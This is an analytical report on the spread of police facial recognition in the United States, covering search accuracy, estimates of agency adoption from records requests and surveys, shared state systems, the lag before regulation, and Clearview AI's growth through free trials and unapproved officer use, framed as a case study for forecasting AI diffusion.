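# Police facial recognition: how fast it spread, when rules followed, and what that implies for forecasting AI diffusion

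## What police face search is and what counts as adoption

Police face search uses software to compare a photograph of an unknown person's face with a large collection of photographs of known people and list possible matches. In a typical search, a detective uploads a still from a shop's security camera, and within seconds the software returns a row of faces from the state's arrest photographs or driving-licence files, most similar first. The detective then decides whether any of them is the person in the still. One Florida sheriff's office began building such a system in 2001. Other American agencies bought their own or borrowed a neighbour's, and as late as October 2016 no state had a comprehensive law on the practice. Because the spread of the tool and the arrival of the rules both left dated records, the case is useful for forecasting how fast other artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities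 will spread.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, the software has three parts. A detector finds the face in the picture, then turns, centres and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, which is too small to show pores or single hairs. A neural network converts the small picture into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator calculates a similarity score from two templates. Developers train the network on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not. The trained network also works on people who were not in the training set.

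The comparator is usually simple code. One option is the cosine of the angle between two templates $a$ and $b$,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to one person. Each developer picks its own scale (some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 19,000), and no standard fixes what counts as a strong match. A low score is ambiguous too, since a blurred photograph of the right person can produce one as easily as a clear photograph of somebody else.

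To run a search, the software compares the template of the unknown face (the probe) with the templates in the database (the gallery) and sorts the results. Some algorithms use shortcuts, and one of them can search 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The operator can set a threshold, a minimum score below which the software returns nothing, but the National Academies note that this is unusual in criminal investigations. Instead, the system returns the closest faces it has, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. The FBI's photo system returns between 2 and 50 candidates, 20 by default, according to *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Finklea, Harris and colleagues, 2020), a briefing for Congress. By default, a search for somebody with no photograph on file therefore still returns 20 faces, all of which an officer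 has to reject.

People are not very good at judging whether a candidate is a match. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a Georgetown University investigation of American police systems, cites a study in which people without specialised training made the wrong decision about a match half the time. The investigation found only eight systems in which specialists reviewed and narrowed down the candidates. The FBI forbids agencies to make an arrest based only on a search of its system, so in principle a candidate is only a lead.

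### Which photographs, and searched when

The searches described so far are retrospective, meaning that police run them after the event on a stored photo or video still. In live facial recognition, police load a watchlist of wanted people, and software checks passing faces on camera against it in real time.

Live use needs a threshold because nobody can look through twenty candidates for every pedestrian, but a threshold makes the software miss more people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, measured this effect for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Searching 12 million people, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that limited false alarms to one search in a thousand, the lowest miss rate was 10.7%. Live watchlists are far shorter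 than 12 million names, which makes the task easier, but street images are much worse than the posed photographs in that test. Garvie and colleagues found that in 2016 Los Angeles had the only US police department that openly claimed to run live recognition, while at least four others had bought the technology or written that they wanted it. Most of the American record therefore concerns retrospective search.

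The gallery of photos that police search matters as much as the software. Mugshot galleries hold arrest photos, and the FBI's had over 38 million searchable ones in 2019. Of the agencies that Garvie and colleagues studied, only the Michigan State Police deleted photos of people who were never charged or were cleared in court. Driving-licence galleries cover nearly every adult who drives. By 2016, at least 26 states let police run or request searches of their licence photos, which made about 117 million people, or 48% of US adults, searchable. A third kind of gallery is scraped from the open web. The company Clearview AI claims to have more than 70 billion such images. Police need a state's cooperation to search its licence photos, but they can search a web gallery through a vendor alone.

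### Early systems, and how accurate the software became

Woodrow Bledsoe's team matched faces by computer in the mid-1960s, with people marking the facial landmarks on each photograph by hand, and Takeo Kanade's 1973 doctoral thesis described a fully automatic system. Police did not use the technology on any scale until much later. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida began setting up its system in 2001, and by 2016 over 5,300 officials from 242 federal, state and local agencies had access to it.

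The FBI has used face recognition in investigations since at least 2011. It runs one service that state and local police can search and another, called FACE Services, that searches on behalf of its own agents. FACE Services ran nearly 215,000 searches between August 2011 and December 2015, and about 4% of them produced likely candidates. Nobody published how many of those candidates were the right person.

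Much of this happened before the software was good. NIST has tested commercial algorithms on the same kinds of photograph for years. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading developer, the Japanese firm NEC, cut its misses by about 30%, while other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. Developers then replaced their hand-designed methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn which features of an image to use. In an exact repeat of the 2013 test, Grother and colleagues found that the share of searches in which the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first had dropped from 4.1% to 0.23% by June 2018, a halving every thirteen or fourteen months. By then, at least 28 developers outperformed the best algorithm of late 2013, so a police force could buy the improvement from many suppliers, though some products still failed in more than half of searches.

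Progress since then has been slower but steady. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, which draws on NIST results up to March 2026, reports that errors on mugshot searches fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025. For a gallery of 12 million, NEC (2024) announced an error rate of 0.12%, and NEC (2026) announced 0.06% in a test dated February 2026. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French rival, reported first place in all of NIST's mugshot tests but did not give an error rate.

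| Test | People in gallery | What counts as a miss | Best miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.6 million | right person not ranked first | 4.1% | Grother and colleagues |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | right person not ranked first | 0.23% | Grother and colleagues |
| 2013 | 1.6 million | right person below a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms | 9.7% | Grother and colleagues |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | right person below a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms | 1.6% | Grother and colleagues |
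| 2025 | 1.6 million | right person below a threshold that allows 0.3% false alarms | 0.05% | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2026 | 12 million | right person below a threshold | 0.06% | NEC |

The 2025 row is not quite comparable with the rows above it, since a looser limit on false alarms makes misses rarer. More importantly, all of these figures come from searching one mugshot against others. When the probe is a kiosk picture and the gallery holds visa photographs, the Federation of American Scientists reports a miss rate about eighteen times higher for the best mugshot algorithm, or roughly one search in 30. Even a kiosk picture is far better than most of what a detective has. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) progressively degraded synthetic faces and searched them with an open-source algorithm.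 Misses increased, most of all with blur and low resolution. Their gallery held only 167 faces, so the direction of the result applies to police work better than its size does.

Face search has improved since 2013, when it failed to identify the Boston Marathon bombers although government databases contained their photographs. NIST's testers later put a photograph of the convicted bomber among 12 million mugshots and searched with pictures from the scene. Every algorithm found him from one picture, which was partly blurred and hid his chin, and ten ranked him first. Another picture was blurrier and taken from above, and no 2023 algorithm found him from it.

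Police began adopting face search well before it had the accuracy that would seem to justify it, because an investigator who will look through a long list of results can get something out of a mediocre algorithm. Pinellas County had already been running searches for more than a decade when the software improved sharply between 2013 and 2018. That improvement made the tools worth having for many more cases, but dating the start of adoption to the mid-2010s instead of 2001 shortens the estimate of how long the technology took to spread by more than ten years.

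### Access, use and intensity of use

The finishing date is just as hard to define. An agency has *access* if it can run or request a face search, whether or not it owns a system or ever uses one. It reaches *use* once its staff have run at least one search. *Intensity of use* is the number of searches they run in a given period.

In an invented example, a department of forty officers gains access to face search in 2008, when its state opens the licence-photo search to every police force, though the chief may not know it. A detective runs the department's first search in 2013, using a still from a petrol station, and the department then runs one or two searches a month. In 2019 a vendor adds a search button to the evidence software on every officer's desk, and the count jumps to fifty a month. The department adopted face search in 2008, 2013 or 2019, depending on whether adoption means access,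 first use or frequent use. If an officer had also used a vendor's free trial in 2011 and told nobody, first use would date from 2011, and a chief answering a survey in 2012 would say in good faith that the department did not use the technology. Use without the leadership's knowledge or permission is *unapproved use*. A shared system, a free trial and a feature added to software the department already has are all *adoption channels*, as is outright purchase.

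Real records show the same gaps. In 2016, Pennsylvania's system was open to all 1,020 of the state's law enforcement agencies, and officials from just over 500 had used it, so Garvie and colleagues could have reported adoption as complete or as half complete. In Ohio, 504 agencies ran 6,618 searches in the system's first eight months, about 830 a month. In the first four months of 2016, 104 agencies ran 1,429, about 360 a month. The number of Ohio agencies that had ever searched could not fall, so it would have held steady or risen while monthly searches fell by more than half. Pinellas County ran around 8,000 searches a month, almost twice as many as the FBI's own unit.

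### The adoption curve and the oversight lag

Plot the share of agencies with access, or with use, against time and the result is an *adoption curve*. For many technologies it has the shape of a stretched S. A few agencies start, others copy them and growth speeds up, and then it slows because few are left to join. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

$$P(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $P(t)$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $t_0$ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and $k$ sets the speed. The curve follows from a simple rule of growth, $dP/dt=kP(1-P/L)$: new adoptions are proportional to the share that already has the tool and to the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes $\ln 81/k$, or about $4.4/k$. With an invented $k$ of 0.4 a year that is eleven years, and the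 stretch from 10% to 50% takes five and a half.

Early data fit very different adoption ceilings almost equally well. Suppose 10% of agencies have adopted and $k$ is again 0.4. If every agency will eventually adopt, growth keeps accelerating for another five and a half years. If only 30% ever will, growth peaks in under two years and the tool never reaches half of all agencies. Access can also jump suddenly. When a state opens its system to every force, access there goes from a handful of agencies to all of them in a day, and a smooth curve describes only the slower growth in use. Actual growth rates can't be fitted until the adoption counts have been presented.

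The National Academies concluded in 2024 that advances in the technology had outpaced laws and regulations. The *oversight lag* measures this gap as the time from a stated adoption milestone to the first binding rule, court ruling or audit that covers the tool. If a state law on face search takes effect in 2021, the invented department's lag is thirteen years counted from access, eight from its first known search and two from heavy use, so a lag means very little without its milestone. By late 2016, fifteen years after Pinellas County started its system, there was still no comprehensive state law, and the lag was growing. An audit would have ended the lag sooner, but when Garvie and colleagues asked Sheriff Bob Gualtieri whether his office audited searches for misuse, he answered, "No, not really."

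Forecasters want to use such lags to estimate a *governance window*, the time between a capability becoming available and its use becoming common enough that rules must change existing practice. The history of police face search may help them estimate this window for new capabilities, or it may show only what happened with one tool that agencies could lend to one another.

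## Surveys and records requests: how many US agencies could search faces

The best-known estimate, by Garvie and colleagues, is that 3,947 of 15,388 US state and local police agencies (25.6%) could search faces by 2016. When two Northwestern University researchers surveyed police chiefs in 2020, only 9.7% reported having the technology. Access to face search is very unlikely to have fallen by more than half in four years. The two studies counted different things in different groups of agencies, and each had a weakness that could change its figure substantially.

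### What 106 records requests turned up

Garvie and colleagues sent public records requests to 106 agencies. They chose the country's 50 largest police forces and others that news articles, company press releases or annual reports had already linked to face recognition. They asked each agency for manuals, contracts, training materials and audits, as well as any agreement that let it search someone else's system or let others search its own. Those agreements mattered more to the national estimate than the contracts did.

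Ninety agencies sent substantive replies totaling more than 15,000 pages. Of these agencies, 44 had a system or had acquired one, and eight had used or bought one but since given it up. The Dallas transit police planned to start using face recognition. Another 24 agencies said they did not use it, and 13 had no relevant records but left it unclear whether they used it. New York's police department refused the request, although it acknowledges using the technology, and 15 agencies never answered.

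Of the 52 agencies that had ever used or obtained a system, eight (15%) gave it up, including the Illinois State Police and the San Jose police. An S-shaped adoption curve only rises, so it cannot represent agencies that stop using the technology.

A "no" in these replies does not reliably show that a department had no access to face recognition. Cincinnati and Columbus both stated that they did not use it, though by then hundreds of Ohio agencies had searched the state's system. Both answers may have been true of the department's own equipment, or of what its chief knew. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an economics thesis on bans of the technology, recounts that Boston's police also claimed never to have used it, although records that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained describe numerous uses by the city's detectives. The records-request site MuckRock and the campaign group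 Open the Government had the same difficulty when they later sent over 112 requests to the largest police agencies. MuckRock's *Police Surveillance* project page explains that departments often claim not to have facial recognition when they have access to it through another agency.

### From 52 agencies to 3,947

Garvie and colleagues did not get their national figure by scaling up the rate in their sample. Applying that rate (52 of 90, or 58%) to 15,388 agencies would have given about 8,900, which would have been a bad estimate because the sample was full of likely users. Only 50 places on the list went to the largest forces, so at least 56 agencies were included because somebody had already connected them with face recognition.

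The 3,947 instead covers agencies that could reach a system, whoever owned it. Garvie and colleagues included those that could run or request searches on their own or another agency's system. They also included those that had the option of doing so once they asked for access, completed training or signed an agreement. If $A_j$ is the set of agencies that can reach system $j$, the quantity they wanted is the size of the combined set,

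$$N=\lvert A_1\cup A_2\cup\dots\cup A_m\rvert .$$

The endnote gives the definition and the total but not the calculation. Known systems show how the total could reach thousands. Pennsylvania's had 1,020 agencies, Ohio's had 504 and Pinellas County's had 242, which makes 1,766, or 45% of the estimated total. Los Angeles County let any officer in the county use its system, and West Virginia's was open to every federal, state, county and local agency that wanted to take part.

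The estimate could be too high for several reasons. Adding up the sizes of the systems would count an agency twice if it can reach two of them. Pinellas County's 242 agencies include federal ones, which are not among the 15,388. An agency that could only apply for access did not yet have it in practice, and its chief may never have heard of the offer.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out any system that nobody reported, along with every agency that could search it. Such systems might have existed in New York, at the 15 agencies that never replied, or among the thousands that were never sent a records request. Newspapers had also reported that police could search licence photos in four states where Garvie and colleagues could not confirm it. The omissions are probably the larger error, because missing a single state system can leave out several hundred agencies, whereas correcting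 for double counting would remove only the agencies that belong to two networks. Garvie and colleagues seem to have thought so too, since they wrote "more than one in four".

The share also depends on which count of agencies is the denominator. The figure of 15,388 is a federal count for 2013. The National Policing Institute, a research body, uses a federal count of nearly 18,000 state and local agencies for 2018. The counts differ mostly because the smaller one covers general-purpose forces, while the larger one also includes specialised forces such as campus police. Dividing 3,947 by 18,000 gives about 22%. Most agencies in either count are small. In 2018, 93% had fewer than 100 sworn officers, leaving about 1,300 larger ones. If all of the larger agencies and none of the smaller ones had adopted face search, the share would be 7%, even though most big cities would be covered.

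Figures like these also change as people repeat them. Taliaferro cites Garvie and colleagues as finding that one in two Americans lived under police who used face recognition, but they found that one in two adults had a photograph in a database that police could search. The origin of another figure in circulation, "about 3,750 agencies", is uncertain. It is probably the 2016 estimate of "one in four" applied to a rounded count of 15,000 agencies, since a quarter of 15,000 is exactly 3,750. If so, a forecaster who treats the two figures as separate observations would count the same estimate twice.

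### One system, hundreds of agencies

Most of the agencies in the estimate never bought a system. They used a shared one, which is the oldest way of adopting the technology. In Pinellas County, Florida, the sheriff's office started its programme with grants from the US Justice Department's community policing office. It bought the software, built the gallery and ran the servers, and other agencies joined by signing an agreement. An Air Force security squadron signed in January 2009, IRS criminal investigators in Tampa in August 2013, the Department of Veterans Affairs police in June 2014 and the Social Security Administration's investigators in December 2014. FBI agents in Florida could search the system directly after completing the training.

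In 2012 Pennsylvania's justice network, which already linked the state's police forces, offered free face search to any municipal, county, state or federal agency in Pennsylvania. A Michigan detective's department needs no software of its own, because the detective can send a photograph to the state police. There, a trained examiner narrows the candidates to one or none, and a second examiner checks the result. San Diego's regional association of governments gave its member agencies a tool for identifying people during stops, and by February 2015 the tool had about 800 registered users in 28 agencies.

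In all of these cases the host pays, often with federal help, and the guest spends time on paperwork and training, so access can jump without a purchase. When Pennsylvania opened its system, the state's 1,020 agencies, equal to 6.6% of the national count, were offered access, but an analyst counting contracts would have recorded a single sale. Free logins can also escape notice because they don't have to pass through a budget, as purchases usually do, where a council member or a reporter may see them.

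Even official investigators can miss this kind of access. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the states whose licence photos the FBI's face search unit could search. Florida was not on the list, but Garvie and colleagues found that FBI agents there could search every Florida driver's photo through Pinellas County.

Sharing also affects how fast rules can reach users, because a host's rules apply to all its guests. Of the 52 agencies, only Ohio's state investigation bureau had a policy that expressly prohibited tracking people for political, religious or other protected speech. It made that policy a condition of using its system, which hundreds of departments had searched. Pinellas County let officers search without reasonable suspicion, so its guests could too. In 2016 a law binding a few dozen hosts could have governed several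 thousand agencies. Governing that many would be much harder if each department or officer got the tool directly from a vendor.

### What the federal survey asks

The Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics survey (LEMAS) is the natural source for counting adopters. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics has run it periodically since 1987. It goes to a nationally representative sample of general-purpose state and local agencies, according to the bureau's *Sheriffs’ Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020*. Neither the Georgetown list nor the Northwestern survey comes close to being nationally representative.

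The 2020 questionnaire lists facial recognition among eleven technologies and asks whether the agency used each "on a regular basis" as of 31 December 2020. A department that searches its state's system only twice a year should answer "No", as should one that has a login but never uses it. The Bureau expects the whole questionnaire, which also covers salaries, firearms and dogs, to take two and a half hours, so respondents are unlikely to spend long asking detectives about one item.

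The 15,388 figure comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' report for 2013. The Bureau published its 2020 tables for local police in November 2023, almost three years after the reference date. The highlights of *Local Police Departments, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023) don't give the share of departments using facial recognition. A draft form for the next survey, the *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey* (2024), existed by late September 2024. If the Bureau kept the 2020 question, the two surveys would measure the same thing four years apart. At the pace of the last round, the new results would appear in late 2027.

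That delay limits the use of official statistics as an early warning. A survey that runs every three or four years and takes another three to report can confirm that a technology spread, but by then legislatures have mostly lost the chance to act early.

### Asking chiefs in small towns

The 9.7% comes from *Surveying Surveillance* (Oliver and Kugler, 2022), which studied what surveillance technology police have outside big cities, because earlier research had mostly covered places like Los Angeles and Baltimore. The median local police department had eight full-time officers in 2008, and more than two-thirds of departments served fewer than 10,000 residents in 2016.

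Between 16 June and 3 July 2020, the survey firm CivicPulse ran an online survey of police departments in places with more than 1,000 residents. It invited the heads of 7,339 departments to respond and promised them anonymity. Nearly nine in ten respondents were the heads themselves. CivicPulse asked whether the department used, or had access to, any kind of facial recognition. Of the 432 departments that answered the main technology questions, 9.7% said yes.

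The share of departments with face search varied little with population. It was 7.4% in places with fewer than 2,600 people, 9.6% in places of up to 10,000 and 10.6% in larger ones. Drones, by contrast, rose from 4.4% in the smallest places to 45.0% in the largest group, and vehicle trackers from 4.4% to 38.5%. A department has to buy a drone, so ownership depends on its budget. Face search would vary less with size if many departments got it free from a host. Three of the six departments that volunteered the name of their system fit that explanation, with two naming Pennsylvania's network and one naming FACES, the Pinellas County system. The groups are small, however, and the 7.4% in the smallest places represents only five departments.

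Of the departments that had facial recognition, 74% used it rarely for investigations, 18% often and 8% never. None had live facial recognition. About 58% had no policy on using facial recognition, and another 18% were still writing one. When Oliver and Kugler asked which technologies the law prohibited the department from using, no respondent named facial recognition. A few places had banned or restricted it by mid-2020, but too few to show up in a sample of this size.

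Of the chiefs who reported having no facial recognition, 56% said it was too expensive, 50% had never seriously considered it, about 20% cited privacy, and none cited unreliability. Cost is a strange reason for having no access in a state with a free shared system. It suggests that at least some chiefs thought the question was about buying a product, in which case some of them had access and answered no.

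A rough check also suggests that the survey missed some access. The agencies that could search the Pennsylvania, Ohio and Pinellas County systems in 2016 were 11.5% of the national count. In a representative sample of 432 departments, about 50 should have answered yes because of those three systems alone, but only 42 answered yes for any system. The comparison is loose, because CivicPulse left out places with fewer than 1,000 people, and Pennsylvania may have many of those. Still, a survey that captured all access would have found many more departments than those three systems account for, since agencies elsewhere could search faces too.

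Non-response is a bigger worry than wording. Only 5.9% of the invited departments replied. If $r$ is the response rate, $p_r$ the share of users among those who replied and $p_n$ the share among those who did not, the true share is

$$p=r\,p_r+(1-r)\,p_n .$$

Only 5.9% of departments responded to the survey, and 9.7% of those reported using facial recognition. The true share could therefore be anywhere between 0.6% and 95%, depending on how many of the other departments used it. If 26.6% of them did, the true share would be 25.6%. Nothing in the survey rules that out, and Oliver and Kugler call systematic non-response bias a possibility. The usual margin of error, about three percentage points either way, applies only if the departments that responded were like those that did not. Police forces are often secretive about surveillance, so departments that used facial recognition may well have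 been less willing to reply.

### Dating adoption city by city

None of these studies gives a start date for each agency, which researchers need to plot an adoption curve and to study the effect of face search on crime.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 US cities in 2016, using data from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, FBI crime reports and census figures. The information on which departments used face recognition probably came from the Bureau. The study used propensity scoring, which estimates how likely each city's police were to use face recognition given the city's characteristics, then compares users with non-users that had been about equally likely to adopt it. This method requires data on which departments had face recognition in 2016, but not on when they got it, so the study gives only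 one point on the adoption curve.

A second study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and used the fact that their police started in different years. In its simplest form, the method fits

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the crime rate in city $i$ in year $t$, $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between cities, $\gamma_t$ absorbs nationwide changes and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. $D_{it}$ is 0 until the city's police adopt face recognition and 1 afterwards, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect. (The published analysis adds further controls of the same kind as $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$.) The 268-city study found lower rates of felony violence and homicide after adoption, while the 2016 comparison found wider racial gaps in arrests where police used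 the tool.

$D_{it}$ is useful for forecasting because its average over the 268 cities in any year is the share that had adopted by then. The study's dataset therefore contains a 24-year adoption curve, the longest for any group of American police forces. The published abstract gives the effects on crime but not the yearly number of adopters, so the curve cannot be drawn from it. The curve would also cover only cities large enough to have good crime data, so it would be a poor guide to departments with eight officers.

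Its start dates would also have the same problems as those in every other record. Suppose a city bought its own system in 2014, but its detectives had been sending photographs to the county sheriff since 2009. Dating adoption to 2014 puts five years of use into the "before" period, which biases the estimated effect and makes adoption look more recent than it was. Taliaferro avoided this problem by studying bans, whose dates are on the public record. Eight Massachusetts municipalities banned the technology between June 2019 and December 2021, though the public record mostly doesn't show when permitted use began there.

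### Putting the figures side by side

| Year | What the figure measures | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | had used or obtained face recognition | 90 agencies that replied, many of them chosen as likely users | 58% | Garvie and colleagues |
| 2016 | could run or request searches, or could apply to | 15,388 general-purpose agencies (2013 count) | 25.6% | Garvie and colleagues |
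| 2016 | the same 3,947 agencies | nearly 18,000 agencies of all kinds (2018 count) | about 22% | Garvie and colleagues; National Policing Institute |
| 2016 | had searched the state's shared system | 1,020 Pennsylvania agencies | about 49% | Garvie and colleagues |
| 2020 | chief reported use or access | 432 local departments | 9.7% | Oliver and Kugler |
| 2020 | used it often in investigations | the same 432 | just under 2% | Oliver and Kugler |
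| 2020 | used it on a regular basis | national sample | none in the highlights | Bureau of Justice Statistics |

Most of the gap between 25.6% and 9.7% would be explained if chiefs reported use rather than access. In Pennsylvania, about half of the agencies with access had ever run a search. If that held elsewhere, some 1,900 of the 3,947 agencies had used face search by 2016, or about 12.6% of the national count, which is close to what the chiefs reported. This estimate applies one state's ratio to the whole country and ignores any growth between 2016 and 2020, so the match is not proof. But it suggests that in the late 2010s at least a quarter of agencies had access, roughly a tenth knew they had it and had used it, and perhaps one in fifty used it often. Forecasters need to specify which of the three they are predicting, because the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

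All of these figures depend on what agencies know about their own use. A records officer can release only the contracts and agreements on file, and a chief can report only the searches that staff have mentioned. Oliver and Kugler warn that their survey will have undercounted because officers in many departments had been using face search without their superiors' knowledge, including through Clearview AI's free trials. Clearview had the most complete record of those trial searches.

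## Leaked logs and company figures: the spread of Clearview AI

On 27 February 2020 BuzzFeed News reported on internal logs from Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of faces scraped from the open web. The logs, provided by an unnamed source, listed organisations with accounts and the number of searches each had run. Police chiefs did not know about some of the searches their officers had run. A year later, BuzzFeed counted 1,803 US public agencies in the data where at least one person had run a search. Clearview had reached these agencies in little more than two years, whereas all other kinds of face search had taken about fifteen years to reach an estimated 1,900 agencies that used them.

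### The company and its product

Hoan Ton-That, an app developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, registered Smartcheckr in February 2017 and Clearview AI that August. BuzzFeed News reported in January 2020 that they had tried other markets before turning to police. A Smartcheckr contractor had offered voter targeting and opposition research to a congressional candidate, in a proposal that Ton-That called unauthorised. In 2018 Clearview applied to a New York programme for retail start-ups, which did not accept it. New York detectives were trying the software by October 2018, but the company did not focus on police until 2019. A list of police technology suppliers made in early 2018 would almost certainly have omitted Clearview.

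An officer uploads a photograph from a phone or computer, and within seconds the software returns similar faces with links to the web pages where they appear. A Clearview search can return nothing, whereas the FBI's system returns a list of candidates by default. According to Clearview AI's *Clearview FAQ*, a 2019 document for police customers, between 30% and 60% of searches produced a hit. A hit only means that some face on the web was similar enough. When a source with access to the app ran computer-generated faces through it for BuzzFeed, two searches returned photographs of real people. Clearview also advertised 98.6% accuracy on a public benchmark, but BuzzFeed did not find the company among the benchmark's published results.

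Clearview's main advantage is the size of its gallery. The company advertised nearly 2 billion images in July 2019 and 3 billion in January 2020. The total was more than 20 billion in March 2022 (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*), and a year later Ton-That told the BBC it was 30 billion (*Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*). It had passed 40 billion by November 2023 (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*), and Biometric Update's current profile page, *Clearview AI*, lists more than 70 billion. In a letter to Congress, Clearview AI (2020), the company's lawyer said it stores copies of public images much as a search engine does. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes an experimental tool that would follow a face search with automated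 research into the person's background and associates.

### What the logs recorded

The raw logs listed about 2,900 institutions, with log-ins, searches and the date of the last search for each. Some had never logged in or never searched. BuzzFeed kept those with at least one account and at least one search, which left 2,228 organisations in 27 countries and nearly 500,000 searches. This wider count includes more than 200 companies, including Macy's and Walmart, as well as foreign police forces and government bodies, so it is a poor measure of how widely American police used Clearview.

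In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published a narrower count in a table of taxpayer-funded US agencies. According to its method note, *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, the table included an agency if at least one person linked to it had run at least one search between 2018 and February 2020. The reporters corrected misspelled names and wrong states, and removed any agency whose existence they could not confirm. The final table covered 1,803 agencies, over 7,000 people and almost 340,000 searches.

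Besides police forces, the table includes federal agencies, 15 state attorneys general's offices, 31 public colleges and universities, and Washington state's fish and wildlife department. If all 1,803 agencies were state or local police forces, they would make up about 10% of the country's nearly 18,000, so the true share was somewhat lower.

On average, an agency in the table had four users and ran about 190 searches, but use was very uneven. Eleven organisations that BuzzFeed named, four of them federal, together ran about 76,000 searches, or 22% of the total. New York's police department ran the most, over 11,000. Mountain Brook, Alabama, a town of about 20,000 people, ran nearly 590. Many of the searches in the total were unrelated to cases, including trade-show demonstrations and officers looking up their colleagues.

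The table also omits some agencies that benefited from the tool. The Illinois secretary of state's office, which ran nearly 8,900 searches, told BuzzFeed that it was helping other agencies with investigations. Records that MuckRock obtained from Atlanta and Gainesville likewise show police offering to run searches for departments elsewhere. The logs list only the agency with the login, so, as with the shared state systems, some agencies that used Clearview through others go uncounted.

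Clearview has never confirmed that the data are accurate. Its lawyer complained in February 2020 of "numerous inaccuracies" in "illegally obtained information", and a year later the company neither confirmed nor disputed the logs. Two days before BuzzFeed's first article, Clearview notified customers of unauthorised access. The Legal Aid Society (2021) obtained the notice from New York police files. BuzzFeed did not say whether its source was connected to the breach.

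Those files allow a rough check. E-mails from Clearview to New York officers in March and April 2019, which BuzzFeed News analysed, report 15 to 87 searches a day, with an average of 45. The department's 11,000 searches average 25 a day over the 447 days from the start of its formal test to the last e-mail in the files. The two figures are compatible if use was heaviest in the early months. Both come from Clearview, but they reached the public by separate routes, and the company wrote the e-mails long before anyone could compare them with the logs.

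### What the agencies answered

BuzzFeed asked all 1,803 agencies whether they had used Clearview. Of these, 337 confirmed that their staff had tested or used it, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not reply. The other 97 included some, such as the FBI, that declined to comment. The first version of the article, which the data site FlowingData quoted, listed 335 confirmations and 1,161 non-replies, so two more agencies seem to have replied and confirmed after publication.

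The 337 confirmations include agencies that first denied using Clearview. Representatives of 69 bodies told BuzzFeed that nobody there had used it, then looked further and found that somebody had. If all 69 are among the confirmations, 279 agencies first denied using it, and at least 69 of those denials, about a quarter, were false. The share is probably higher, because the other 210 denials include one from the Bergen County sheriff's office in New Jersey, where the logs show more than 7,800 searches.

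This allows a rough estimate of how much Oliver and Kugler's survey of police chiefs could have missed. Of the 337 agencies that eventually confirmed use, 268 (80%) did so when first asked. Those 268 are 49% of the 547 agencies that gave a clear answer. If chiefs in the 2020 survey recognised use at the same rates, the true figure behind their 9.7% would be between 12% and 20%. The adjustment is crude, since the survey covered every kind of face search and took place after months of news about Clearview, which may have prompted some chiefs to check. It also doesn't correct for the 94% of departments that did not respond to the survey.

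Officials at 34 agencies told BuzzFeed they had found staff using Clearview without approval. Most agencies in the table never answered, so 34 is a minimum. The Los Angeles police department had more than 25 unapproved users, who ran nearly 475 searches. It banned commercial face recognition in November 2020 after BuzzFeed asked about them. In Chula Vista, California, a small number of officers signed up on their own in 2019 to look into threats against schools, though a police captain later said, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington state put Clearview into a course for officers without permission. The course was open to federal, state, local and tribal police, so one unapproved account could have introduced the tool to many other forces.

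Police paperwork would not always have revealed such use. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports on suspects. The colleague replied that general wording about "investigative techniques" would do. In the New York files, Hendrix and Carter (2021, *Emails between NYPD and Clearview AI obtained by FOIL request prompt questions*) found repeated references to personal phones and a request for accounts under personal e-mail addresses. An internal audit of department computers and contracts would miss searches officers ran that way.

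### How a free trial spread through a department

How Clearview reached individual officers is unusually well documented, because public records requests turned up the company's e-mails. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2021) published those that one detective in the state received.

On 9 July 2019 the detective got an alert advertising Clearview from CrimeDex, a service that police and fraud investigators use to circulate pictures of suspects. The advertisement described Clearview as being like Google Search for faces and linked to a free trial "with no strings attached". CrimeDex's staff added that they did not normally send vendors' advertisements but were making an exception because colleagues had solved cases with Clearview. The message went to subscribers in every US state and much of Canada. The mailing lists of POLICE Magazine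 and PoliceOne, a police news site, carried similar offers that year. Officers therefore heard about Clearview from sources they already trusted, not through their departments' purchasing offices.

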